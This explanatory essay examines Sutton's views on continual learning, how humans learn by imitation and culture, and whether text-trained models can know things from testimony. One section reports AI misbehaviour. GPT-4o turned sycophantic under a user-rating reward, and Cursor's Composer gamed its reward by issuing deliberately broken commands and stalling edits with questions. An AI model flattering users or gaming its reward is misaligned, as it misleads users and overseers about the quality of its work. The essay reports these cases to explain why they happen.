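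Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". The first part of his cure is to have the network learn a separate step size for each weight. A method he published in 1992 shows how this can work. A weight's step size grows when successive corrections move the weight in the same direction, and shrinks when they cancel out. Corrections from lemon trees would lower the shared number and corrections from ferns would raise it again, so the shared number's step size would shrink. The lemon number would keep moving down until it was right.

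The second part is continual backpropagation, which Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues described in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). Ordinary training gives a network random weights only once, at the start. Sutton thinks the variety they provide is lost as training continues. Continual backpropagation tracks how useful each unit is and occasionally replaces a few of the least useful with new random ones. A new unit has no influence on the output at first, so it does no harm before training has had a chance to make it useful.

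To test this, the researchers trained networks on a long series of small tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. With ordinary training, accuracy on new tasks was as high as 89% early on but fell to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. With continual backpropagation, the networks kept learning new tasks well to the end. The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk while the friction of the ground kept changing. A standard algorithm got worse over time, while continual backpropagation, combined with a penalty on large weights, maintained its performance much better.

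These experiments measured whether a network could still learn something new, not whether it remembered the first pair of pictures after seeing the 2,000th. They are strong evidence of a problem few people had noticed, and of a remedy for it. The claim that forgetting is curable depends more on the learned step sizes, which nobody has yet shown to work in a large language model. Javed doesn't think a company could simply start updating an existing model with the new algorithms. It would have to train a new model from scratch, because the network would need to learn its step sizes from the beginning along with everything else.

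### The Oak architecture

Both remedies belong to a larger design that Sutton calls Oak. According to the abstract of his talk *The OaK Architecture* (Amii, 2025), every component of an Oak agent learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent creates its own abstractions in five stages.

For example, a household robot might first construct a feature, such as a signal that is on when it is standing at the front door. It then sets itself the subtask of turning that signal on. By trial and error, it learns an option, a way of behaving that gets it to the door from wherever it is. Next, it learns a model of the option, which predicts how long the trip takes and where the robot ends up. Finally, it plans with that model, so it can consider "go to the front door, then fetch the post" without planning each turn of its wheels.

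Sutton says this would let an agent keep its own knowledge correct, whereas in a language model people check the knowledge during post-training and then freeze it. Most of the design is still a plan. Continual deep learning is only the second of the twelve steps in *The Alberta Plan*, and Sutton hopes to have it working in the next couple of years. He went too far when he said the field has no examples of a system that learns a model and then plans with it, because DeepMind's MuZero learned a model of board games and used it to plan each move. Javed's correction, that nobody has done this with abstractions the system discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

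Oak Lab aims to build an agent with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed conceded that just storing that many weights would probably take more than 20 watts with present technology.

### Consequences of what?

The woman with the lemon tree may well have thanked the chatbot as soon as it answered. Her thanks would have been a real consequence of the advice, but based on how it sounded rather than its effect on the tree. A system that learned from those thanks immediately would have learned to recommend more water.

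OpenAI ran into this problem on 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

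More ratings of the same kind would only have made the model better at being liked.

Users' behaviour can be a better signal than their approval, and Cursor rewards Composer partly for edits that survive in the code. A model can exploit this kind of reward too. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded those attempts instead of penalising them. At another stage, it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both behaviours and changed the reward.

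Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, measured what happens when a model learns from reactions for weeks without human oversight. He gave very small language models jobs to do by day and trained them each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In a simulated online shop, models that learned from the true outcome went from 13 points to about 62 out of 100 within a week, and one kept nearly all of that gain for a year. Models that judged their own work, with access to the customer's comments, reached about 52 on the sixth day, fell back to their starting level after two weeks, and ended the year at 5. The models mostly learned to complete a purchase at all, so the scores are weak evidence of subtler skills.

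A separate judge that read only the customers' reactions worked better when it could tell politeness from praise. One version counted remarks such as "thank you so much for trying to help me" as praise, and three of the five models that relied on it were trained on failures on the first night and never recovered. A later version, which first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict, kept four out of five models close to the best for two weeks, though they got worse afterwards.

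In another test, the models changed flights and orders in a database that the customers couldn't see, so getting better at reading customers couldn't have solved the problem. Customers sincerely thanked a model for work it hadn't done. Of the conversations the judge accepted for training, 80% were failures, and the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in a month. Training on the true outcome also lowered the rate, to 13%, apparently because most of the successes came from one kind of task and the model got worse at the others.

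Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do later, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking. A chatbot could ask the woman after a month how her tree is. But the tree might have recovered because spring came, regardless of the advice. Measuring the effect of the advice would require choosing at random who gets it, as in the hospital's coin-toss trial. A company with millions of users can do that, as Cursor does when it compares two versions of a model, but a personal assistant that learns from one woman and her lemon tree can't. This is a reason to pool some lessons, even if Javed would rather have the model to himself.

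## How much humans learn by imitation and from culture

People pooled what they learned long before software companies did. A neighbour who had lost her own lemon tree to waterlogged soil could have told the woman to check for a drainage hole. Defenders of language models often compare pretraining to this kind of learning, since children also spend years absorbing what others know before they can do much with it. Sutton thinks the comparison is wrong about how children and other animals learn.

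### Muscles, school and squirrels

His main argument is that nobody gives an infant examples of the muscle movements it should make, as supervised learning would require. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is also true in school. A teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but the pupil still has to find the movements that pronounce the word. Javed added that copying another person's movements wouldn't work. If he moved his mouth, tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does, he would make a different sound, so only he can discover how to say "Paris" himself.

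Sutton also thinks that school and culture add little to the ways of learning that people share with other animals. He told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, and he called language "a small veneer on the surface". In the later interview he granted that learning from others is "extremely important". These statements are compatible if he means that culture greatly affects what people achieve but has very little effect on how their brains learn. Javed likewise wants machines to learn about human culture as one part of their experience.

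The point about muscles identifies a real difference. A language model is trained on tokens and outputs tokens, so every example has the same form as its own output. A child never gets examples of the muscle movements she has to make, but she does get examples of the result. When someone says "Paris", she hears the word and has to find the movements that produce it.

### Examples of results

In 1992 Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart analysed this kind of learning, which they called learning with a distal teacher. The learner first finds out what its actions lead to, and can then use an error in the result to correct the action.

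Suppose a girl wants to match a note of 300 hertz and her voice produces 260. If babbling has taught her that each extra unit of tension in her vocal cords raises the pitch by 20 hertz, she needs (300 − 260)/20 = 2 more units. Her father would need a different tension for the same note, which is Javed's point. Babbling taught her a small transition model in Sutton's sense, which she could learn only by making noises, but she got the note itself from somebody else.

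Some animals also learn by imitation. A young white-crowned sparrow memorises an adult's song and later practises until its own song resembles it. In 1965 Masakazu Konishi reported that birds sang abnormally if he deafened them after they had memorised the song but before they practised it. The sparrow therefore needs trial and error as well as an example. This supports Sutton's view that practice is important, but it is hard to reconcile with his remark that no basic animal learning process is called imitation.

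A sparrow can hear how close its song is to the one it is copying. Copying a facial expression is harder, because people can't see their own faces without a mirror. A baby that copies a frown must match a movement it sees to a movement it only feels. The entry on imitation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this the correspondence problem, and for decades psychologists thought babies were born able to solve it.

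### Do newborns imitate?

The evidence came from *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates* (Meltzoff and Moore, 1977). In the more careful of its two experiments, 12 babies aged 16 to 21 days sucked on a dummy while the experimenter stuck out his tongue or opened his mouth. The dummy stopped them from responding during the demonstration, so he couldn't adjust his performance to theirs. He then took it out and kept a blank face for two and a half minutes. An assistant who didn't know the design counted the babies' movements from video. The babies made each gesture more often after seeing it than after seeing the other one.

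Four decades later, Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, recruited 106 babies and tested them at one, three, six and nine weeks. They showed the babies two moving objects and nine gestures, including sticking out the tongue, making a happy face and making an "mmm" sound. The babies never made a gesture significantly more often when shown that gesture than when shown every one of the alternatives, at any age. Comparing sticking out the tongue only with opening the mouth would have suggested imitation at one week and at nine weeks, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared it with a happy face.

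Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, replied that the study had 11 flaws, including demonstrations that were too short and some sounds that newborns can't make. They also reanalysed the data and found that, at all four ages, babies made more tongue movements in response to the tongue demonstration than they did on average in response to the other ten demonstrations, by 0.24 to 0.40 standard deviations.

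An average can hide the comparison that matters, though. Suppose babies stick out their tongues 0.60 times per period when they see a tongue, 0.55 times when they see any of three other facial expressions, and 0.30 times when they see any of the remaining seven models. The average for those ten is 0.375, far below 0.60, although the babies hardly distinguish a tongue from a smile. The real data had roughly this pattern. Over the whole study, babies made significantly more tongue movements in response to the tongue than to seven of the models, but not more than in response to the open mouth, the happy face or the sad face. Meltzoff and colleagues reasonably reply that 39 of the 40 separate comparisons went in the direction they predicted and that few real effects would pass all ten tests.

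The wider literature doesn't settle whether newborns imitate. In *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, Davis, Redshaw and colleagues combined 336 results from 33 groups of newborns and found a large average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. None of the 13 differences in method they tested explained why some studies found imitation and others didn't, but the institution where the researchers worked did predict the results. Either a few laboratories are doing something right that nobody has identified, or the effect comes from how researchers choose to analyse ambiguous behaviour. *Neonatal mimicry of caregivers at home*, a small study in which webcams filmed 17 babies while their parents made faces at them, found moderate evidence against the babies copying tongue movements.

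It now looks doubtful that newborns imitate. When Patel said that children learn first by imitation, Sutton asked, "What about the first six months?" It was a good question because Oostenbroek and colleagues think imitation may first appear at six to eight months.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that children learn to imitate. When a baby frowns and her father frowns back, she feels one frown while seeing another, and ordinary association links the two. The encyclopedia describes an experiment with adults that supports this by showing that training can change the tendency to imitate. Watching someone move an index finger normally activates the muscles of the watcher's own index finger. After people had practised moving their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, the same sight activated the little finger muscles more.

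If Heyes is right, imitation is built from processes that people share with other animals, as Sutton would expect. But the origin of imitation is little evidence of how much people learn by imitating once they can do it. Reading also has to be learned, and adults still learn a lot from books.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children copy more than they need to, and more than chimpanzees do. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda how to get food out of a box. The demonstrator first removed a bolt on top of the box and pushed a rod into the hole beneath it, where the rod hit a barrier. She then opened a door at the front and used the rod to pull out the food, and only these steps at the front were necessary.

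With an opaque box, the chimpanzees copied the useless steps as well as the useful ones. With a transparent box, they could see that the rod struck a barrier, and they tended to go straight to the front. Children aged three and four copied the useless steps with both boxes.

The children may have thought that the adult wanted them to copy everything. To rule this out, Whiten, Allan and colleagues left a similar transparent box among the games at Edinburgh Zoo (*Social Learning in the Real-World*, 2016). While a real visitor stood nearby, a researcher posing as a visitor opened the box and moved away. Of the 100 people who saw her and then opened the box, 84 performed some or all of the useless steps, and adults copied as much as children. Of the 121 people who opened it without seeing anyone else do so, 18 performed any of those steps.

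Psychologists call this overimitation. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, studies have found it in several human cultures but in no other primate. Other animals do learn from each other. *Faithful replication of foraging techniques along cultural transmission chains* (Horner, Whiten and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees passed foraging techniques from one to the next. In 1980 Peter Weigl and Elinor Hanson reported that red squirrels became efficient at opening hickory nuts sooner if they had watched an experienced squirrel eat them.

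These animals may be picking up something fairly simple. Tennie (2010) objects that Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees could have learned only which holes to use, since poking sticks into holes comes naturally to them. Humans seem unusually ready to copy a whole procedure, including parts that make no sense to them.

### The cassava problem

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Joseph Henrich explains why that habit might be useful. Bitter cassava, a root that feeds people across the tropics, contains chemicals that release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, the starch and the liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but let the fibre and starch sit for two more days before baking them.

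Henrich imagines a mother who relies on her own judgement. She would soon find that boiling the root removes the bitter taste and prevents vomiting and diarrhoea. The grating, washing and waiting would look like a waste of several hours a day, so she would drop them, and her family would seem well. But enough cyanide would remain to damage the thyroid and the nerves, and the damage might take years to appear. By then she would have little reason to blame a food that everyone around her also ate.

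The mother has acted, observed the results and changed her behaviour, as Sutton says a learner should, and doing so harms her children. His methods can handle delayed consequences, but only if the learner goes through the delay many times, as a program can by playing a million games of chess. The mother raises only one family, so she would do better to copy her own mother, including the steps that look useless.

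The Portuguese took cassava to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods of preparing it. Many African communities now have their own ways of soaking and drying the root, but Henrich notes that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem there.

### Where the ground truth came in

Nobody had to understand cyanide for the procedure to spread. If families that follow it are healthier, they leave more children to copy it, and neighbours may copy them too. Suppose that one family in a hundred uses the full procedure, and that each generation these families gain 10% more descendants and imitators than the rest. The ratio of users to non-users then grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation, and the procedure reaches half of all families after

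ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48 generations

or about 1,200 years. After four centuries, it would have reached only about 4% of families. No mother could notice a 10% difference among her own few children, but the population as a whole can respond to it.

So the practice was tested against ground truth, which was whether people fell ill. The testing took place over centuries and across thousands of families, and the girl who learns the recipe from her mother gets the result without taking part. Sutton could say that this is trial and error on a larger scale, and Patel suggested something similar when he said culture may be a kind of reinforcement learning. But the girl herself learns the recipe almost entirely by copying. Whether she knows the food is safe or only acts as if she does is a question for the philosophy of testimony.

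In an experiment published in 2019 by Maxime Derex and colleagues, students adjusted the weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. They worked in chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and the next student saw the settings and speeds from the last two. The wheels got faster along the chains, but the later students understood the physics no better than the first. When students could also pass on written theories, the theories were often wrong or incomplete, and they narrowed what the next student tried.

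Consequences don't always filter out harmful practices. European doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years, although it harmed most of them. Many patients recovered anyway, and the doctors credited the bleeding. Consequences correct a practice only if they differ enough between people who follow it and people who don't, and if others copy those who did better.

A language model that learns the cassava recipe from an anthropologist's book is in much the same position as the girl. The log loss trains it to reproduce the steps, which work because they were shaped by what happened to people who ate the root. But people also repeat stories because they are funny, flattering or alarming. The model therefore learns from untested rumours along with recipes that generations of cooks have tested, and the loss rewards it for predicting either.

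Culture doesn't always depend on copying movements, either. The encyclopedia mentions an experiment in which groups of people built towers from raw spaghetti. Later groups improved as much when they could see only the previous group's finished tower as when they could watch it being built. Stone hand axes take hundreds of hours of practice to make well, however closely the learner watches. As with the sparrow's song, learners get the target from others and work out the movements through practice. Sutton is right that most of the hours go into practice, but few people would think of practising these skills without the target.

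### What blind people know about colour

Text gives a language model descriptions of things without any sight of them. The closest human case is what people born blind know about how things look. John Locke and other empiricist philosophers thought such people could learn little about colour beyond empty words.

In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny tested 20 adults blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults on what animals look like. Participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially on everything except colour.

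Sighted people found colour the easiest of these features to put into words, so if blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have known colour best. Their answers suggested instead that they had worked out appearances from what kind of animal each one was and how it lived. For example, they judged that bats have skin like other mammals but are shaped like birds.

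In a second study, from 2021, Kim, Bedny and two other colleagues found that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups reasoned about colour in the same way. They thought two bananas were more likely to share a colour than two cars. They thought the same of two stop signs, because a stop sign's colour has a purpose. The groups also made similar judgements about objects the researchers had invented. The blind participants had learned more from language about how colour works than about which things have which colour.

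This is good evidence that people can learn how part of the world is organised without perceiving it, and that they do more than repeat sentences they have heard. A computer can extract some of the same information from text. In a reply to the first study, Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan showed that statistics about which words appear together partly predict people's judgements of what animals look like.

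The comparison with language models is limited. The blind participants lacked only one sense and had stroked dogs, handled toy animals and felt shape and texture for themselves, while a text-only model has no senses. They could also ask about anything that puzzled them. A blind man who wonders whether his socks match can hand them to a friend. He still has to take the friend's word for it, but the answer is about the socks he chose to ask about.

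### Evolution, childhood or a library

Patel compared pretraining to childhood. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, preferred a comparison with evolution when he responded to the Sutton interview in October 2025, and called pretraining "our crappy evolution". He pointed out that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within tens of minutes, which it could never do if it began by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution had already given it most of what it needed to run. Nobody can rerun evolution on a computer, so developers use human text to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work.

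His argument weakens Sutton's use of animals. If squirrels are born with much of their ability, watching them doesn't show how much a learner can achieve by trial and error alone. But evolution and pretraining reach their starting points differently. Evolution selected genes by their consequences for survival, without copying anyone's behaviour, while pretraining selects for agreement with text.

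Evolution and pretraining also pass on different things. The human genome has roughly 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds 2 bits per letter, or about 0.75 gigabytes. A language model with 70 billion weights stored at 2 bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. The genome is too small to hold that much knowledge, so most of what evolution gave people must be ways of learning. Patel raised this objection when he interviewed Karpathy later that month, and Karpathy accepted part of it. He said that pretraining supplies both knowledge and general methods of solving problems, such as in-context learning, and he suspected that models might do better with less of the knowledge.

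The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models with writing, print and libraries rather than with animals or children. She and her colleagues call such tools cultural technologies, which help people use what others have found out. She thinks asking whether a language model is intelligent is like asking whether a university library is. In a 2023 paper, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik distinguish transmission, which passes on what people already say or do, from truth-seeking, in which a learner tests its ideas against the world. They think children do both, while language models only transmit.

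The researchers illustrated the difference with a test of inventiveness. Suppose someone needs to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, which people associate with compasses, a teapot with a round base, or a stove, which is no help. In some questions, the researchers asked which object goes with the compass, and in others, which one would solve the problem.

| Who answered | Chose the associated object when asked what goes together | Chose the useful object when asked to solve the problem |
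|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| text-davinci-003 (an older OpenAI model) | 60% | 9% |

The oldest model in the table nearly always failed to pick the teapot. GPT-4, released only a few months later, came within ten percentage points of the children. The paper's title says that models cannot do this "(Yet)", and the results suggest that the "(Yet)" was wise. All these models are now several generations old, so the test is little evidence of what current ones can do. It was also a weak test of truth-seeking, because the children, like the models, chose from a list and never got to try the teapot.

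Gopnik's distinction holds up better than the experiment. Log loss rewards transmission, since it favours predicting "Sydney" on a forum where people write that Sydney is Australia's capital. But the distinction describes how pretraining works, and a system that later runs experiments and learns from the results does something no library does.

### What a child can do with what it hears

By a generous estimate, a child has heard 100 million words by her early teens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times as many. This ratio exaggerates how much more efficiently the child learns, because she has also been seeing, touching and moving all that time, but the gap still makes her years of listening a poor model for pretraining.

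Children also learn in a different order from language models. A child grabs, drops and chews things for about a year before she says her first words, so when someone tells her that a cup is hot, she already knows what it is like to touch things and pull her hand away. A language model is trained on the sentence first and acts, if at all, only after pretraining. Nobody has shown that starting with text limits what a machine can eventually learn, and the experiments with reinforcement learning after pretraining suggest that this order can work well in mathematics.

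Children also choose what to find out. In a study published in 2007, Michelle Chouinard analyzed recorded conversations and found that young children ask more than one question a minute when talking with adults. They often ask again if an answer doesn't satisfy them. A base model can't request text during pretraining to reduce its uncertainty.

Children can also test what people tell them. Samuel Ronfard, Eva Chen and Paul Harris showed children in China a set of Russian dolls of different sizes and asked which was heaviest. The children pointed to the biggest. The experimenter told some of them that the smallest was the heaviest, then left the room. Schoolchildren who had heard this claim were more likely to pick up the dolls and check than those who had not. Preschoolers who had heard it were not. Most of the preschoolers had accepted what the experimenter said, and they didn't test it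 even though the dolls were within reach.

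## When other people's reports give knowledge of the world

The preschoolers who believed the experimenter about the dolls ended up with a false belief, but children also learn a lot of history and geography by believing what people tell them. A five-year-old whose father tells her that Australia is a continent seems to know it, though she can't check it. Philosophers call her source testimony, which covers anything one person tells another in speech or writing, and a model trained only on text has no other source.

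### Hume and Reid

In 1748 David Hume argued that we may trust what people tell us because we have observed "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses." Philosophers who follow him are called reductionists, because they reduce trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they require a hearer to have positive reasons for thinking a report reliable, and these reasons must not rest on testimony. Some reductionists want evidence that people in general tell the truth, while others want evidence about the particular speaker and occasion. For example, you might believe a friend who says he has bought a puppy because you remember visiting him after he announced other new pets and seeing them there.

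Thomas Reid disagreed in 1764. He argued that trust would grow with age if it came from experience, but "if it is the gift of Nature, it will be strongest in childhood", which is what we find. He thought that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that a hearer is justified in believing a report unless she has reason to doubt it. C. A. J. Coady is his best-known modern defender.

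Coady's main objection to Hume is that nobody has done the checking that Hume requires. To confirm what Alice says, I usually ask Bill, and to find out whether Bill is honest, I ask Carly. I have never confirmed most of what I believe about history or medicine in any other way. Coady pointed out that even Hume relied on other people's observations when he described the evidence for trusting testimony.

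The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* recounts James Van Cleve's reply that he has personally confirmed thousands of reports. He has seen the Grand Canyon and the Taj Mahal, and he has often found beer in the fridge after someone told him it was there. He thinks the number of successful checks matters, not the share of all reports he has checked. The weakness of this reply is that reports differ so much that confirming the ones about beer is poor evidence that reports about Greece 2,500 years ago are true.

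Reid's view has its own difficulty, which Jennifer Lackey illustrates with a notebook dropped by visiting aliens. It seems to be in English and to say that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. A reader has no reason to doubt this, but she also has no reason to think that the aliens use the words as we do, or that they aren't joking. Lackey thinks it would be irrational to believe the notebook.

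### A learner that has checked nothing

Van Cleve's reply can't help a base model, because the model has never compared a report with the facts. Pretraining compares text with more text, which is like checking Alice's report by asking Bill. By Hume's standard, then, a base model has no justification for trusting anything in its training data.

Tomoji Shogenji's defence of Hume covers small children but not base models. To learn what "cup" means, a child has to notice that people say it when cups are present, and the same observations show her that what people say is usually true. Later she confirms their reliability many times a day without trying, whenever an expectation based on what they said proves correct. A base model learns to use the word "cup" without having seen any cups. An agent built on the model can test some of what it reads, for example by following a software manual and seeing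 whether the program runs. But most of the evidence it collects this way will be about software.

Coady also argued more generally that testimony must be reliable. In his argument, anyone interpreting Martians' language would have to assume that what the Martians say mostly fits their surroundings, so if a language can be interpreted, most of what its speakers say must be true. Peter Graham answered by imagining honest people who understand one another perfectly but whose faulty perception or memory leaves them with mostly false beliefs about anything beyond their immediate surroundings. A network could learn to predict these people's writing very well, but it would mostly be learning their mistakes.

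Reid's standard is easier for a base model to meet, since it doesn't require any checks. But Reid was describing a learner who believes what she hears. Pretraining teaches a network to predict reports whether or not they are true, so a model that gives "Sydney" a high probability on the careless travel forum isn't trusting the forum.

A learner who trusts by default must also respond to reasons for doubt. Lackey describes Quinn, a man so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin says. When Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him, but he would have believed him even with overwhelming evidence that Kevin was lying. Lackey concludes that Quinn doesn't know that Kevin is moving. A network that absorbed every document equally would be like Quinn. Networks that represent the difference between true and false statements do somewhat better, though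 they have learned to detect disagreement with other documents rather than falsehood itself.

Young children aren't good at spotting unreliable speakers either. Sanford Goldberg suggests that their knowledge depends partly on parents who notice false reports and shield them from those reports. Developers do something similar when they filter training data and correct a model's answers. If Goldberg is right, a model with this help might count as knowing things it could not have verified. This resembles the arrangement Sutton objected to in 2001, in which people have to find the machine's errors.

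### Five witnesses

Although a base model can't compare a report with the facts, its training data show which reports agree. How strongly that agreement supports the reports depends on the witnesses.

Suppose a bridge was as likely to be open on Monday as closed. Five people, each right 70% of the time, independently say that it was open. The probability that they are right is

0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 98.6%

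| The five witnesses, who all agree | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|
| Independent, each right 70% of the time | 98.6% |
| The same, but each of the last four had a 50% chance of copying the first | 87% |
| The same, but the last four all copied the first | 70% |
| Independent, each right 50% of the time | 50% |
| Independent, each right 30% of the time | 1.4% |

If four witnesses copied the first, their reports add no evidence to the first one. If each witness is right half the time, their reports are no more informative than coin tosses. If a common misconception makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right, their agreement is strong evidence for the opposite of what they say.

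Being right half the time is worthless only because there are two possible answers. Suppose instead that there are eleven equally likely suspects for a theft, and that each of two witnesses names the thief half the time and otherwise picks one of the ten innocent people at random. If both name the same person, the probability that this person is guilty is

0.5² / (0.5² + 10 × 0.05²) = 91%

The philosopher C. I. Lewis pointed out in 1946 that independent witnesses who are mistaken or lying will rarely tell the same story, because there are so many false stories to choose from.

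Lewis added that each report must have some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour later denied this, arguing that if enough independent witnesses agreed, the truth of their reports would be the only available explanation. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a proof by Erik Olsson, building on work by Michael Huemer, that supports Lewis. If a single report leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, the witness was as likely to make it whether the claim was true or false. The chance that several independent witnesses all make such reports is the product of their individual chances, so it is also the same whether the claim is true or false. Any number of these reports therefore leaves the claim's probability unchanged. Huemer has since questioned whether the proof defines independence correctly, but the definition is the standard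 one.

Coherence is how well a set of statements fits together. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that no general measure of it guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, even if the witnesses are independent and somewhat credible. Bovens and Hartmann found pairs of sets where one is more probable at some levels of witness reliability and the other is more probable at others, so any fixed ranking of the two is sometimes wrong. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, more coherent sets were usually more probable, so coherence is still useful, though fallible, evidence of truth.

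### Copies and eyewitnesses on the web

Much of the web is copied, but a few independent observers can be enough. Suppose a hundred pages say that the bridge was open, and every page after the first had a 90% chance of copying it. The rest came from people who looked for themselves and were right 70% of the time. If the bridge was open, a later page agrees with the first with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97. If it was closed, the figure is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. When all the pages agree, the odds that the bridge was open are

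(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.97 / 0.93)⁹⁹ ≈ 151 to 1

or 99.3%. So widespread copying doesn't make text useless as evidence about the world. But if the ten or so people who looked all consulted the same faulty timetable, their agreement counts for little more than one report.

The log loss doesn't include this calculation, because it rewards a model for matching how often pages make a claim, even if most of those pages are copies. Removing duplicate pages helps, but it leaves in rumours that people have retold in their own words.

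Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how small networks handle contradictory text. Each mathematics problem appeared in the training data with one correct and one wrong solution, so a network that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50%. When the errors were random, a network with 86 million weights gave the correct solution a probability of 59%. When the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed a single false rule, the probability was 49%. Larger networks, with up to 3 billion weights, gave the correct solution about 55% when the errors were random and 50% when they followed a rule.

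Comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one can exaggerate this preference. If the wrong answers to a problem can take twelve forms, a network with no preference between correct and wrong answers might assign 50% probability to the correct answer and about 4% to each wrong form, so the correct answer would look strongly preferred. Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of all the possible wrong answers, which showed that the simpler comparison had exaggerated the effect three- or fourfold.

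The random errors resemble Lewis's false witnesses, each with a different story, while the consistent errors resemble witnesses who share a faulty source. The comparison is loose, because the experiment didn't give the networks several reports on the same problem. The networks also preferred correct solutions to those from one false rule of a different kind, for reasons Krestnikov couldn't identify. But the main result suggests that training removes some scattered mistakes and leaves shared ones in place. Repetition made the shared mistakes worse. When solutions from the false rule outnumbered correct ones by three to two, the network preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs.

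### Could the learner work it out again?

In his essay *Truly Part of You*, Yudkowsky makes a much stricter demand than Hume or Reid. He recommends asking of any belief, "Could I regenerate this knowledge if it were somehow deleted from my mind?" Someone who has heard from a physicist that light is waves can answer "waves" in a quiz. But if she forgot it, she could relearn it only by asking a physicist again. And if he had told her instead that light is made of "little curvy things", she would still expect the same things to happen.

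In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a shepherd drops a pebble into a bucket whenever a sheep leaves the fold and takes one out whenever a sheep returns. An apprentice can copy this perfectly without understanding it. But if the apprentice drops in an extra pebble by accident, he won't know what to do. Yudkowsky thought it dangerous to tell an AI facts that it couldn't learn for itself, for much the same reason.

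The test is too strict as a definition of knowledge. A historian who forgot when Caesar crossed the Rubicon could not work it out by thinking, and would have to go back to the documents. The test works better for mathematics and methods, where language models can sometimes pass it. A model that has learned to multiply can work out the product of 17 and 23 even if it has never seen the answer.

Sutton's principle that a system should verify its own knowledge is easier to satisfy than Yudkowsky's demand. A tourist may be unable to work out where her hotel is, but if a stranger tells her it is three blocks away, she can walk there and see. The apprentice could count the sheep and discover that the bucket is wrong, even if he could never have invented the bucket system. A learner that starts from reports can therefore meet Sutton's demand while failing Yudkowsky's, provided that it can check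 the reports against the world.

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, applies a similar distinction to language models as receivers of testimony. He compares two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." A laboratory may produce it from a calibrated instrument, whose logs and repeat measurements can expose an error. A text-only model may produce it because such numbers are common in reports of this kind. The sentence means the same in both cases and may be true in both. The model benefits from the corrections that laboratories made before publishing, because these shaped its training text. But once training ends, it cannot receive any information about a new sample.

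Reynolds suggests testing his account by giving a model different kinds of help, but he doesn't report any such experiments. Giving the model access to records should mainly improve answers that depend on records, while letting it compare several of its own answers should mainly improve consistency. If each kind of help improved every task equally, his distinctions wouldn't help explain how models succeed and fail.

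### The teacher who does not believe her lesson

A chatbot also gives testimony, or something like it, to its users. Many philosophers have held that a hearer can gain knowledge from a speaker's word only if the speaker has that knowledge. On this view, if chatbots don't know anything, users can't gain knowledge from a chatbot's word.

Lackey's best-known counterexample is a creationist teacher called Stella. She has read the textbooks on evolution, but her religious commitments prevent her from believing that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She teaches it anyway because the school requires it, and her pupils believe her. Lackey argues that the pupils now know something their teacher doesn't.

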